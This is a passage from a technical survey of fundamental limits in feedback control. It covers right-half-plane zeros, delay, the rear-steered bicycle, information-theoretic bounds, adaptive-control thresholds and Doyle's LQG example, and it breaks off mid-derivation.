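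The bound is 1.2 if $z$ is ten times $p$, 3 if $z$ is twice $p$, and 21 if the two differ by 10 percent. In the last case, a relative model error of 5 percent at the worst frequency can destabilize the loop with any controller.

Real designs usually do worse than the bound, because reaching it would require $|S|$ to stay at its peak value at every frequency. For an inverted pendulum on a cart, with equal masses and only the cart's position measured, Seron and colleagues calculate a minimum of 5.83 for both peaks. The controller they designed had much larger peaks.

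### Why unlimited bandwidth no longer helps

The peak bound leaves open where the amplification has to occur. The answer comes from the Poisson integral, which Seron and colleagues obtain by noting that $\tilde S$ has neither poles nor zeros in the right half-plane. The value of $\ln|\tilde S|$ at any point there is consequently a weighted average of its values along the imaginary axis. At a real zero $z$, this gives

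$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,\frac{2z}{z^2+\omega^2}\,d\omega = \pi\sum_i \ln\left|\frac{z+p_i}{z-p_i}\right|.$$

For a stable plant the right-hand side is zero, so attenuation and amplification again balance, but now each frequency is weighted. The weight is roughly constant below $z$ and falls as $1/\omega^2$ above it. It integrates to $\pi$ over all frequencies, with half of the total below $z$ and only 6 percent above $10z$. Slight amplification spread over a wide high-frequency band therefore contributes very little, and most of the amplification that balances the attenuation must occur around and below $z$. The result does not assume that the loop gain falls as $1/s^2$, so a slower roll-off does not avoid the constraint.

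Suppose that the plant is stable and that the designer wants $|S| \le \alpha$ up to a frequency $\omega_1$. The weight of that band is $\Theta = 2\arctan(\omega_1/z)$, and the best the designer can do is to spread the amplification evenly over everything above it. This gives

$$M_s \ge \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{\Theta/(\pi-\Theta)}.$$

Under the earlier specification of $|S| = 0.1$ up to 10 rad/s, the peak of $|S|$ must be at least 1.17 with a zero at 100 rad/s, 2.6 with a zero at 20 rad/s, and 10 with a zero at 10 rad/s. These bounds hold even with infinite available bandwidth.

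Seron and colleagues point out that $\Theta$ is also the phase lag that the zero adds at $\omega_1$. This explains the old rule that loop gain should fall below 1 before a right-half-plane zero adds much lag. The alternative is to control tightly only at frequencies well above $z$ and accept amplification below $z$.

One of Schuster's examples has a zero at 2 rad/s and an adjustable gain $k$:

$$L(s) = \frac{k}{s}\cdot\frac{2-s}{2+s}.$$

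At low frequencies $|S|$ is about $\omega/k$, so raising the gain improves rejection of slow disturbances. But it also raises the peak of $|S|$, which is 1.5 at $k = 0.5$, 2.5 at $k = 1$ and 5.3 at $k = 1.5$. At $k = 2$ the loop reaches the edge of instability. If the plant has a right-half-plane zero, high enough gain always destabilises the loop, because the closed-loop poles move towards the plant's zeros as the gain rises.

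### Delay

At real frequencies, the factor $e^{-s\tau}$ for a delay of $\tau$ seconds has magnitude 1 and adds only phase lag. At an unstable pole $p$ its magnitude is $e^{-p\tau}$, yet $T(p)$ still has to equal 1, so the rest of $T$ must make up the difference. The function $T(s)e^{s\tau}$ is stable, has the same magnitude as $T$ at every frequency and equals $e^{p\tau}$ at $p$. By the maximum modulus principle,

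$$\max_\omega |T(j\omega)| \ge e^{p\tau}.$$

If a plant has an unstable pole $p$ and a delay $\tau$, the peak of $|T|$ is at least $e^{p\tau}$, the factor by which a deviation grows before the controller's response to it can arrive. Åström lists the same bound for the peak of $|S|$. If the plant also has a right-half-plane zero $z$, the minimum peak of $|T|$ is $e^{p\tau}\,|(z+p)/(z-p)|$.

Åström, Klein and Lennartsson (2005), in *Bicycle Dynamics and Control*, apply the product $p\tau$ to human operators. They put the limit for comfortable manual control at 0.2 and state that nothing can stabilize a system with $p\tau$ above 2. The second claim is too strong for controllers in general because, in theory, a controller with an exact model of the plant and delay can predict the plant's state and stabilize it for any $p\tau$. But at $p\tau = 2$ the peak of $|T|$ is at least 7.4, so a 14 percent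 model error at the peak frequency would be enough to destabilize the loop.

### Rules of thumb

To get design rules out of these bounds, an engineer has to decide how large a peak is tolerable. Suppose the limit is 2, and the specification is $|wS| < 1$ with

$$w(s) = \frac{s/2+\omega_B}{s}.$$

The specification $|wS| < 1$ at all frequencies, with $w(s) = 1/2 + \omega_B/s$, keeps $|S|$ below 2 everywhere and below about $\omega/\omega_B$ at low frequencies. Since $S(z) = 1$ at a real right-half-plane zero $z$, the peak of $|wS|$ is at least $w(z)$. A controller can therefore meet the specification only if $w(z) < 1$, which requires the bandwidth $\omega_B$ to be less than $z/2$. A similar calculation for $T$ shows that a real unstable pole $p$ needs a bandwidth above $2p$. With a delay $\tau$, even the ideal response $T = e^{-s\tau}$ gives $|S| = 2\sin(\omega\tau/2)$, which reaches 1 at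 about $\omega = 1/\tau$, so the bandwidth must be less than about $1/\tau$.

Schuster combines the requirements for a pole and a zero into $z > 4p$. For a pole and a delay, the condition is $p\tau < 1/2$. The two are about equally strict, since the minimum peak is 1.67 at $z = 4p$ and 1.65 at $p\tau = 1/2$. A zero at $z$ limits performance about as much as a delay of $2/z$. The lowest possible integral of the squared error after a unit step is also $2/z$ for a stable plant with such a zero, and $\tau$ for a plant with a delay of $\tau$.

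For an unstable plant, the available bandwidth has to be well above $2p$, so that the loop gain can fall to 1 within it.

Other sources give numbers that look different. The rules in Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019) are that the closed loop must be faster than $p$ and slower than $z$, which seems twice as lenient. The underlying specification is the same, however, and only the definition of bandwidth differs, by a factor of two. Åström instead gives limits on the crossover frequency $\omega_c$, where the loop gain falls to 1:

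$$p\sqrt{\frac{M_s+1}{M_s-1}} \;\le\; \omega_c \;\le\; z\sqrt{\frac{M_s-1}{M_s+1}}.$$

For $M_s = 2$, these limits can be met only if $z$ is at least $3p$, the value at which the peak bound equals 2. A ratio $z/p$ of 4 leaves a little slack.

### The bicycle that steers from the rear

A bicycle with a steered rear wheel has both an unstable pole and a right-half-plane zero. The pole arises because any bicycle falls over like an inverted pendulum, and the zero comes from the steering. To turn left, the bicycle must first swing its rear wheel out to the right. *The right way to ride the wrong bike* (Coller, 2025) shows that the sideways acceleration from this swing opposes the centripetal acceleration of the turn. The swing acceleration is proportional to speed and the centripetal acceleration to speed squared, so their balance depends on how fast the bicycle is going.

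In the simplified model from Automatic Control LTH, the transfer function from steering angle $\beta$ to lean angle $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\theta(s)}{\beta(s)} = \frac{k\,(z-s)}{s^2-p^2}, \qquad p = \sqrt{\frac{mg\ell}{J}}, \qquad z = \frac{V}{a}.$$

The mass $m$ is 70 kg, its height $\ell$ is 1.2 m, the moment of inertia $J$ is 120 kg m², and $a$, the horizontal distance from the unsteered wheel to the centre of mass, is 0.3 m. These values give $p$ of about 2.6 rad/s and $z$ of about $3.3V$ rad/s, with the speed $V$ in metres per second. An ordinary bicycle has the same pole, but its zero is at $-V/a$, in the left half-plane, where it does not cause this problem.

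At 5 m/s the zero is at 16.7 and the smallest possible peak of $|S|$ is 1.4. At 1.6 m/s it is 2.9, and at 1 m/s it is more than 8. Near 0.8 m/s the pole and zero cancel and the rider loses control altogether. A change of variable makes the reason visible. If $x = \dot\theta + p\theta + k\beta$, the equation of motion gives

$$\dot x = p\,x + k(z-p)\,\beta.$$

Without steering, $x$ grows as $e^{pt}$, and steering affects it only through the factor $z-p$. When $z = p$, no steering strategy can keep this model upright. At lower speeds the factor is negative, so the rider has to steer the opposite way.

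Åström and colleagues describe a full-scale test from the late 1970s, when a US highway safety agency wanted a motorcycle with rear steering. The contractor found unstable poles with real parts of 4 to 12 rad/s at speeds from 3 to 50 m/s and advised against building it. The agency insisted, and no one kept the motorcycle on two wheels for more than about 2.5 seconds. With a human delay of 0.2 seconds, their rough figure for bicycle steering, the delay bound alone gives a minimum peak between 2.2 and 11 for these poles.

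A system subject to a bound of this kind may still be controllable in practice, as another machine shows. Richard Klein, an engineer at the University of Illinois, built a rear-steered bicycle in 1986 that became known as unridable. He offered a prize for riding it, which had reached $5,000 by 2006, and hundreds of people failed. Coller estimated that the bicycle's pole and zero cancel at 2.1 m/s and that a rider would fall before getting past that speed, and so decided to stay below it. After about a month of practice on a similar bicycle, Coller rode Klein's along the prescribed path at about 1.1 m/s.

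That is close to half the cancellation speed, where $k(z-p)$, which varies as $V(V-ap)$, is most negative and reversed steering therefore has the most effect. Coller still struggled, occasionally steering by more than 60 degrees in a fraction of a second, and could stay up only between 0.7 and 1.6 m/s, where the minimum peak runs from 2 to more than 7. The ride shows that the bicycle is not strictly "unridable", but it fits the theory, which rules out control only at the cancellation speed and predicts a very small margin nearby. According to Coller, *Limitations on Control System Performance* (Åström, 2000) had recommended that $z/p$ be either above 4 or below 0.25, and Coller's ride was between these limits.

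### Several inputs and outputs

When a plant has several inputs and outputs, $P$ and $S$ are matrices, and a zero at $z$ means that no input growing as $e^{zt}$ can affect one particular combination of outputs. The constraint $S(z) = 1$ then applies only in that direction. An unstable pole has an output direction too, and the two interact only so far as they line up. If $\varphi$ is the angle between them, the same argument as before gives

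$$\max_\omega \|S(j\omega)\| \ge \sqrt{\sin^2\varphi+\left|\frac{z+p}{z-p}\right|^2\cos^2\varphi},$$

where $\|S\|$ is the largest gain over all directions. With $z = 1.1p$ the bound is 21 if the directions coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. At 80 degrees it is still 3.8, so a near-cancellation can do damage even through a small overlap.

An extra input can remove a right-half-plane zero. On an ordinary bicycle, the response of the path to steering torque has such a zero, so a sustained push on the handlebars to the left eventually takes the rider to the right. Åström and colleagues attribute many motorcycle accidents to novices who do not know this when they try to steer away from an obstacle. Experienced riders also lean their upper body, and this second input removes the zero.

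### Changing the plant instead of the controller

Knowing the command in advance helps with these bounds, as it does with Bode's integral. For the plant $(z-s)/(z+s)$, Schuster shows that an input of $2e^{zt}$ before a planned step and 1 afterwards makes the output follow the step perfectly, because the early input produces no output. A digital controller can convert its output to a continuous signal in a way that removes the zero from the sampled model, but Seron and colleagues warn that the difficulty remains between the samples, where the model does not capture it.

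Schuster treats achievable control quality as a property of the plant, which an engineer can alter only by changing the apparatus, the sensors or the actuators. Moving a sensor may be enough. For the pendulum on a cart, whose rod has a tenth of the cart's mass, the peak of $|S|$ is at least 42 if the controller measures only the cart's position. Measuring the position of the rod's far end instead removes the right-half-plane zero and the bound it imposes, but the loop must still be fast enough for the unstable pole.

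Adding sensors does not always help. Åström and colleagues suggest adding tilt and yaw-rate sensors to the rear-steered bicycle, which formally removes the zero, but they caution that the rider then depends on the electronics. At the speed where the zero cancels the unstable pole, the sensors would be useless because steering has no effect on the growing mode. The bicycle would need another actuator or a different shape.

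Coller's students built a rear-steered bicycle with the saddle higher and closer to the unsteered front wheel, which cut the cancellation speed from 2.1 m/s to about 0.4 m/s. At 2.1 m/s, where steering cannot balance Klein's bicycle, the minimum peak for the new one is about 1.5. Of the people Coller watched, everyone who gave it a strong enough initial push could ride it.

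## Which limits survive for nonlinear and adaptive controllers

The bounds so far assume a linear controller that stays the same over time. A real controller may switch between modes, saturate or revise its model while it runs, and proofs that use $S(j\omega)$ do not cover these cases. Some of the limits still hold for every controller that acts only on past measurements, others hold in a weaker form, and a few disappear.

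Two of the limits carry over directly because their arguments don't need a transfer function. With an unstable pole $p$ and a delay $\tau$, a disturbance still grows by the factor $e^{p\tau}$ before any controller's response arrives, and no algorithm can balance the model of the rear-steered bicycle at its cancellation speed.

### Losing the sensitivity function

A nonlinear device can change the frequency of a sinusoid. For example, a device that squares its input turns $\cos\omega t$ into $(1+\cos 2\omega t)/2$, a constant plus a sinusoid at twice the frequency. Doubling the input also quadruples the output, so no single number per frequency can describe the device. An engineer can still divide the spectrum of the error by the spectrum of the disturbance, but with a nonlinear controller this ratio generally depends on the disturbance, as Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007) point out in *Fundamental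 Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*.

Seron and colleagues instead treat $S$ and $T$ as operators, rules that turn one whole signal into another. The identity $S+T=I$ still holds because it depends only on how the loop is wired. They measure an operator by its Lipschitz gain, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. When the loop has the nonlinear equivalent of a right-half-plane zero, the gain of $S$, if finite, must be at least 1. When the open loop is unstable, the gain of $T$ must be at least 1. This is much weaker than the linear bound. For the rear-steered bicycle at 1.6 m/s, linear theory gives a minimum peak of 2.9, while the operator theorem gives only 1.

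A version of the waterbed effect also survives. Seron and colleagues report a 1991 theorem by Jeff Shamma about plants with an admissible disturbance that no bounded input can cancel, even approximately. On such a plant, if a sequence of controllers drives the error energy in a chosen frequency band towards zero, the response to some admissible disturbance grows without limit. The theorem gives no growth rate, so a designer can't use it to calculate a peak.

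### Entropy instead of area

Information theory gives a more quantitative replacement. A random signal's differential entropy measures how spread out its possible values are, and its entropy rate is the entropy per time step. For a linear discrete-time loop, the average of $\ln|S|$ over frequency equals the entropy rate of the error minus that of the disturbance. *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Iglesias and Zang, 2002) uses this difference to define Bode's integral for loops that have no transfer function.

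Iglesias and Zang prove that the difference in entropy rate between the error and the disturbance is zero for a nonlinear loop that is stable both with and without feedback, provided that the influence of old inputs fades. At time $k$ the disturbance $w_k$ equals the error $e_k$ plus a correction that depends only on earlier errors. The matrix of derivatives of the disturbances with respect to the errors is therefore triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1. A map with determinant 1 preserves volume and hence entropy. Because this argument does not require linearity, Iglesias and Zang conclude that Bode's result follows from causality, meaning that the controller cannot react to a disturbance before it arrives.

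What the loop conserves is entropy, and entropy determines the area under $\ln|S|$ only if the signals are Gaussian. A nonlinear controller can exploit the difference. Suppose that the plant is stable and that the disturbance follows the rule

$$d_{k+1} = 1-2d_k^2.$$

This sequence is chaotic, and for typical starting values its terms are uncorrelated, so its spectrum is flat like that of white noise. No linear, time-invariant controller with a one-step delay can reduce its mean square. A nonlinear controller that uses the rule that generates the sequence can compute the next value from the current one and cancel it completely. This is consistent with the entropy theorem, because a sequence determined exactly by its past has no finite entropy rate to conserve. If the disturbance is white Gaussian noise instead, past values don't help predict the next one, so no causal controller can reduce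 the mean square.

### The data-rate theorem

An unstable plant keeps generating uncertainty, which feedback has to remove. Take

$$x_{k+1} = 4x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k|\le W,$$

and suppose that the controller knows $x_k$ only to within an interval of length $\ell$. Without a new measurement, that interval is at least four times as long one step later. A message of $R$ bits can distinguish $2^R$ parts of the interval, so after the message and one step of growth the length is $4\ell/2^R + 2W$. With 3 bits per step this is $\ell/2+2W$, which settles at $4W$. With 2 bits it is $\ell + 2W$, which grows forever. The controller therefore needs more than 2 bits per step.

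In general, stabilizing a linear plant requires a channel capacity, in bits per step, of

$$C > \sum_i \max\{0,\log_2|\lambda_i|\},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the factors by which the plant's modes grow or shrink in each step. Martins and Dahleh (2005), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, give a proof that covers every causal way of encoding the measurements and computing the input. If the state stays bounded although the plant multiplies deviations by 4, the inputs must have cancelled the growth from the initial state ever more exactly. Someone who saw only the signal entering the plant could therefore work out the initial state four times more precisely with each step, which means that the signal carries at least 2 bits per step about it.

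A channel with enough capacity can still leave the mean-square error unbounded. Suppose each message to the plant above can hold 100 bits, but the channel loses one message in ten at random. The capacity is 90 bits per step. The probability of losing $n$ messages in a row is $0.1^n$, while the squared error grows as $16^n$ over such a run, so the contribution of these runs to the mean square grows as $1.6^n$.

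For a real unstable pole $p$ in continuous time, the minimum data rate is $p/\ln 2$ bits per second. The rear-steered bicycle, with $p$ of about 2.6 rad/s, needs only 3.8 bits per second, which almost any sensor can supply. The limit is universal but often very loose, and it does not account for the zero that makes this bicycle hard to ride.

### Bode-like inequalities

Stabilization uses up part of the channel's capacity, and only the rest is available for rejecting disturbances. Martins and Dahleh consider a linear, time-invariant plant with a Gaussian disturbance and an error that is statistically stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change with time. They define $S(\omega)$ as the square root of the ratio of the error and disturbance spectra and prove that

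$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log_2 S(\omega)\,d\omega \;\ge\; \sum_i\max\{0,\log_2|\lambda_i|\}$$

and

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\min\{0,\log_2 S(\omega)\}\,d\omega \;\ge\; \sum_i\max\{0,\log_2|\lambda_i|\} - C.$$

The encoder and controller can again be nonlinear or time-varying, subject to technical conditions on their memory. The first inequality has the same right-hand side as Bode's integral, but it is now a lower bound on the area instead of its exact value. A nonlinear controller can make the error non-Gaussian, and a non-Gaussian error has less entropy than a Gaussian one with the same spectrum, so the area must be larger for the entropy to be the same.

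If the plant with growth factor 4 has a channel of 3 bits per step, stabilization takes 2 of those bits, so the attenuation can average at most 1 bit over all frequencies. Reducing $S$ to 1/4 over half of the frequency range would use all of that attenuation. By the first inequality, the geometric mean of $S$ over the other half would then have to be at least 64. Faster sampling gives a smaller growth factor per step. With a factor of 1.1 and the same attenuation, the geometric mean over the other half would have to be at least 4.8.

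A controller can beat Bode's limit if it receives advance information about the disturbance. Martins and colleagues show that a preview channel of capacity $C_p$ lowers the right-hand side of the first inequality by $C_p$. For a stable plant, one bit of preview per step could at best halve $S$ at every frequency. They also show in a case study that such bounds can be attained. A later paper, *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels* (Martins and Dahleh, 2008), states the underlying conservation principle that causal feedback cannot reduce the differential entropy that outside sources put into the loop.

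Other work relaxes the remaining assumptions. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) extends Bode's formula to a class of nonlinear plants and recovers the original as a special case. In continuous time, *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* (2018) uses mutual information rates for signals that are not stationary, for which the integral is undefined. (The mutual information between two quantities is the amount, in bits, that one reveals about the other.)

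### Cost bounds for a given sensor

An engineer usually wants to know how well a task can be done with a particular sensor, and entropy rates do not answer that directly. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, bound the expected reward of any policy, whether it is a neural network or a hand-written planner. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound needs two numbers. One is $R^\perp$, the best expected reward without looking at the sensor, and the other is the mutual information $I$ between the sensor reading and the state. The best achievable reward $R^\star$ then satisfies

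$$R^\star\log_2\frac{R^\star}{R^\perp}+(1-R^\star)\log_2\frac{1-R^\star}{1-R^\perp}\;\le\; I.$$

Suppose a robot must choose the right one of four equally likely doors. Guessing gives $R^\perp = 1/4$, and with one bit of information the inequality caps the success rate at 81 percent. A sensor that identifies the right door 81 percent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the others, supplies one bit and reaches the bound. A sensor that reveals only which pair of doors contains the right one also supplies one bit, but the robot then succeeds only half the time. The bound accounts for the amount of information but not its usefulness for the task.

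Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to many steps by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last decision. They test it on robots that must avoid lava, catch a falling object, or avoid obstacles using a noisy depth sensor. The method can also prove that one sensor is better than another for a task, if some policy using the first exceeds the bound for the second. However, it requires bounded rewards and a finite set of actions, and it measures information using the states that occur without feedback.

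That last choice makes the bound loose when feedback works well. Suppose a sensor's noise has standard deviation 0.1. A reading can supply up to 3.3 bits if the state's standard deviation is 1, but only about 1.2 bits if good control has reduced it to 0.2.

Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, remove all three restrictions. They compare the real loop, $P$, with a fictitious one, $Q$, in which the plant obeys the same dynamics but the sensor readings are random numbers unrelated to the state. The Gibbs variational principle says that, for any cost $J$ and any $\beta>0$,

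$$\mathbb{E}_P[J] \;\ge\; -\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{-\beta J}\right]-\frac1\beta D(P\|Q),$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. With the best choice of random readings, $D$ equals the sum over time of the mutual information between state and reading. In the fictitious loop the controller is in effect blind, so the first term on the right is no lower than the smallest value that any fixed plan of inputs $u$ can give. If $\bar I$ is an upper limit on the total information, the optimal cost $J^\star$ therefore satisfies

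$$J^\star \ge \sup_{\beta>0}\left\{\inf_u\left(-\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\beta J(u)}\right]\right)-\frac{\bar I}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The bound can be refined by letting $\bar I$ depend on the cost. A controller with low cost must keep the state concentrated, which limits how much information the sensor can provide. Let $\Phi(J)$ be the lower bound obtained from the most information compatible with cost $J$. Then $J^\star\ge\Phi(J^\star)$, and because $\Phi$ falls as $J$ rises, $J^\star$ is at least the single value where $J=\Phi(J)$, which can be found by bisection. The argument assumes Gaussian sensor noise, a cost that splits into separate state and input terms, and a state cost that grows at least quadratically.

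The first test was a scalar LQG problem (a linear plant with quadratic cost and Gaussian noise), whose optimal cost has an exact formula. The bound was over half of this cost when the sensor noise had a standard deviation of about 2, and over 80 percent at about 10. Pacelli and Theodorou call this moderate noise, but without control the state of this plant varies with a standard deviation of only about 0.32. At a noise level of 10, the sensor is almost useless, and the best controller does little better than one with no sensor.

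The second test used a Dubins car, a simple model that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to follow a figure of eight while measuring its position but not its heading. With sensor noise of 0.1, the new bound was about 10 percent of the cost of a standard controller, so the true optimum could lie anywhere between the two. Using the information available without feedback gave a negative bound, which is uninformative because the cost cannot be negative. The computed bound is only approximately certified, because the check that the minimization over $u$ found the true minimum relies on a constant estimated from samples.

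### How much uncertainty adaptation can handle

An adaptive controller learns about the plant while controlling it. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, surveys theorems about how much ignorance any such controller can overcome. One of them concerns the plant

$$y_{t+1}=f(y_t)+u_t+w_{t+1},$$

where the disturbance is bounded and the controller does not know the function $f$. The measure of uncertainty, $L$, is essentially the steepest slope that $f$ can have over long distances, ignoring bounded irregularities. Xie and Guo proved that one feedback law can keep the state bounded for every such $f$ if

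$$L<\tfrac32+\sqrt2\approx 2.91,$$

and that at or above this value every feedback law fails for some $f$. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) calls the threshold the Xie–Guo constant.

The successful controller finds the past state nearest to the current one and assumes that the plant will respond as it did then. It cancels the predicted response and aims for the middle of the range visited so far. Once the current state is very close to an earlier one, the controller can follow a reference signal instead.

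Fixed linear controllers cannot match this, even if $f$ is just $ay$ with an unknown constant $a$ between $-L$ and $L$. The law $u_t=-ky_t$ gives the loop $y_{t+1}=(a-k)y_t$, which is stable at both $a=L$ and $a=-L$ only if $L<1$. Memory helps, since $u_t=-0.9y_{t-1}$ gives the loop $y_{t+1}=ay_t-0.9y_{t-1}$, which is stable for every $|a|<1.9$.

No linear, time-invariant controller can reach $L=2$, though. If the controller has transfer function $K(z)$, define $G(z)=1/(z+K(z))$. Stability for every allowed $a$ requires $G$ to be analytic on and outside the unit circle and never to take a real value of size $1/L$ or more there. Schwarz's lemma implies that the coefficient of $1/z$ in such a function is less than $2/L$. Since $G$ behaves as $1/z$ for large $z$, its coefficient is 1, so $L$ must be less than 2. The nearest-neighbour controller exceeds this limit and also handles nonlinear plants.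 If the designer knows that the plant is linear, an adaptive controller can estimate $a$, which removes the upper limit on $L$.

Faster growth is harder to control, even when the designer knows its form. Suppose that $f(y)=\theta y^b$ for large $y$, with Gaussian noise and only the coefficient $\theta$ unknown. Guo reports that a controller based on least-squares estimates of $\theta$ stabilizes the plant if $b<4$. If $b\ge4$, the state has a positive probability of diverging faster than exponentially under any feedback law. This limit depends on the noise, because without it a single observation could reveal $\theta$ exactly.

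A rough calculation explains the number 4. Noise of size 1 in the step from $y_{t-1}$ leaves an error of about $1/|y_{t-1}|^b$ in the estimate of $\theta$. The part of the next response that the controller fails to cancel is then about $|y_t/y_{t-1}|^b$. With $m_t=\ln|y_t|$,

$$m_{t+1}=b\,(m_t-m_{t-1}).$$

A runaway solution $m_t\propto z^t$ with $z>1$ needs $b=z^2/(z-1)$. The smallest value of this expression is 4, at $z=2$.

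*Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026) proves that if the exponent is also unknown, the critical value for bounded disturbances falls to $3\sqrt3/2$, about 2.60. The same kind of calculation gives this number. Two unknowns require two observations, and the older, less accurate one determines the error, so $m_{t-2}$ replaces $m_{t-1}$. The condition becomes $b=z^3/(z^2-1)$, which has its minimum of $3\sqrt3/2$ at $z=\sqrt3$.

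Whether the possible exponents form a finite list or a continuous range matters much more than how widely they are spread. Liu shows that one controller can stabilize every plant with a coefficient in a given bounded interval if the exponent is either 3 or 3.01, but that no controller can if the exponent may be anything between 3 and 3.01. For any finite list of exponents, the threshold remains 4.

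More unknowns make matters worse. Guo's survey includes a theorem that feedback generally cannot stabilize a polynomial plant with any leading exponent above 1 if it has enough unknown coefficients. When $f$ is completely unknown, extra dimensions have a similar effect. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, extends the Xie–Guo threshold to states with $d$ components and finds that for large $d$ it is approximately

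$$1+\frac{\ln d}{2d}.$$

For $d=100$ the largest tolerable slope $L$ is below 1.141. A plant with $L<1$ stays bounded without control, so in 100 dimensions feedback raises the tolerable slope by at most about 14 percent. These are worst-case results, and the plant on which a controller fails may be very unusual. Knowing more about the form of $f$ can help a great deal.

A plant that changes while the controller is learning sets a further limit. In one of Guo's examples, a linear plant has two possible slopes, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and switches between them with probability $q$ at each step without the controller seeing the switch. Feedback can stabilize it exactly when

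$$(A_2-A_1)^2\,q(1-q)<1.$$

If $q=1/2$ the slopes must differ by less than 2, but if $q=0.01$ they can differ by as much as 10.

Several of these thresholds depend on the controller acting only once per step. For a continuous-time plant $\dot x=f(x)+u$ whose unknown $f$ grows no faster than slope $L$, Guo's survey gives limits on the sampling interval $h$. A stabilizing controller exists if $Lh<\ln4\approx1.39$, and none exists if $Lh>7.53$. The survey leaves the range in between open. At $L=10$ per second, sampling every 0.13 seconds is fast enough and every 0.76 seconds is too slow.

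## A counterexample: an optimal controller with no safety margin

The limits described so far apply to every controller, but they do not show how much margin a particular design method leaves. By the 1970s control theorists had high hopes for LQG control, which computes the controller that minimizes an expected quadratic penalty for a linear model with Gaussian noise. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this controller can be barely stable. The paper's full abstract is "There are none," meaning that LQG control guarantees no stability margin.

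### A filter and a regulator

LQG control starts from a model of the form

$$\dot x = Ax + bu + \text{noise}, \qquad y = cx + v,$$

where $u$ is the input and the state $x$ lists the variables that determine the plant's future motion. The controller sees only the measurement $y$, which contains sensor noise $v$. Its task is to minimize the long-run average of $x^\top Qx + Ru^2$, in which the designer chooses $Q$ and $R$ to weigh deviations against control effort.

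The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects its state estimate $\hat x$ by a gain $k$ times the gap between the actual and predicted measurements. A linear-quadratic regulator then sets $u = -g\hat x$. By the separation principle, the designer can compute the two gains independently. The best $g$ is the same as if the controller could measure the whole state exactly, and the best $k$ depends only on the plant and the noise.

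The separation relies on an exact model. Suppose that the real actuator is $m$ times as strong as the filter assumes. The estimation error $e = x-\hat x$ then obeys

$$\dot e = (A-kc)e + (m-1)bu + \text{noise}.$$

When $m = 1$, the input drops out and the error dies away whatever the controller does. For any other $m$, the control disturbs the estimate, which determines the control. This extra feedback path is absent from both separate designs.

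### The regulator's guaranteed margins

Taken alone, the regulator is remarkably robust. Its gain is $g = b^\top X/R$, where $X$ solves the Riccati equation

$$A^\top X + XA + Q - R\,g^\top g = 0.$$

Write $\phi = (j\omega I - A)^{-1}b$ for the response of the state to a sinusoidal input, so that the loop transfer function is $L = g\phi$. Multiplying the Riccati equation by $\phi$ on the right and its conjugate transpose $\phi^*$ on the left, then rearranging, gives

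$$R\,|1+L|^2 = R + \phi^* Q\phi.$$

The last term cannot be negative, so $|1+L|$ is at least 1 and $M_s$ is at most 1. By the earlier formulas, the loop stays stable if its gain falls by up to half or rises by any amount, or if its phase shifts by up to 60 degrees.

The regulator avoids the waterbed effect because its loop gain falls only as $1/s$. The gain of physical loops falls faster, as Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) note in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, so the guarantee can hold only approximately in hardware.

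The guarantee is also limited to errors at the plant's input and does not cover changes elsewhere in the plant. Holmberg, in *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"*, discusses an example in which the tolerance to variations in the plant itself is arbitrarily small. For a plant with several inputs, Lehtomaki and colleagues prove that the same margins hold for simultaneous errors in all inputs if $R$ is diagonal, and give an example with a non-diagonal $R$ in which the margins almost vanish. Postlethwaite (2000) writes in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* that in a sampled system the margins approach the guaranteed values only as sampling gets faster.

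Engineers still rely on the guarantee where it applies. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) relies on it at every flight condition for a controller that suppresses an aircraft's rolling oscillations. The design includes an observer, but it does not contribute to the loop at the actuators. The guarantee does not cover the yaw-rate measurement, where the observer limits the tolerable gain increase to 32 decibels.

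### What people hoped for

*Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979) recalls that optimal control had promised the best possible performance, guaranteed stability and designs that a computer could produce automatically, but that few of these benefits had materialized. When the team began its project at Honeywell in 1974, it assumed that studying the regulator with full state measurement would be enough to close the gap between theory and practice.

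LQG controllers had shown signs of trouble before Doyle's note. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe one for a Trident submarine that made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. They blame such failures on neglect of stability margins, but they were writing two decades later. Athans and his students proved the regulator's margins for several simultaneous inputs only in 1975 and 1976. Whether any of this protection survived the addition of a Kalman filter was an open question until Doyle's note.

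### Doyle's example

Doyle's plant has two states, one input and one measurement:

$$\dot x = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}x + \begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}u + \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix}w, \qquad y = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix}x + v.$$

The noises $w$ and $v$ are white, with intensities $\sigma$ and 1. The weights are

$$Q = q\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad R = 1,$$

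so the cost penalizes $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The two Riccati equations have simple solutions, and the optimal gains are

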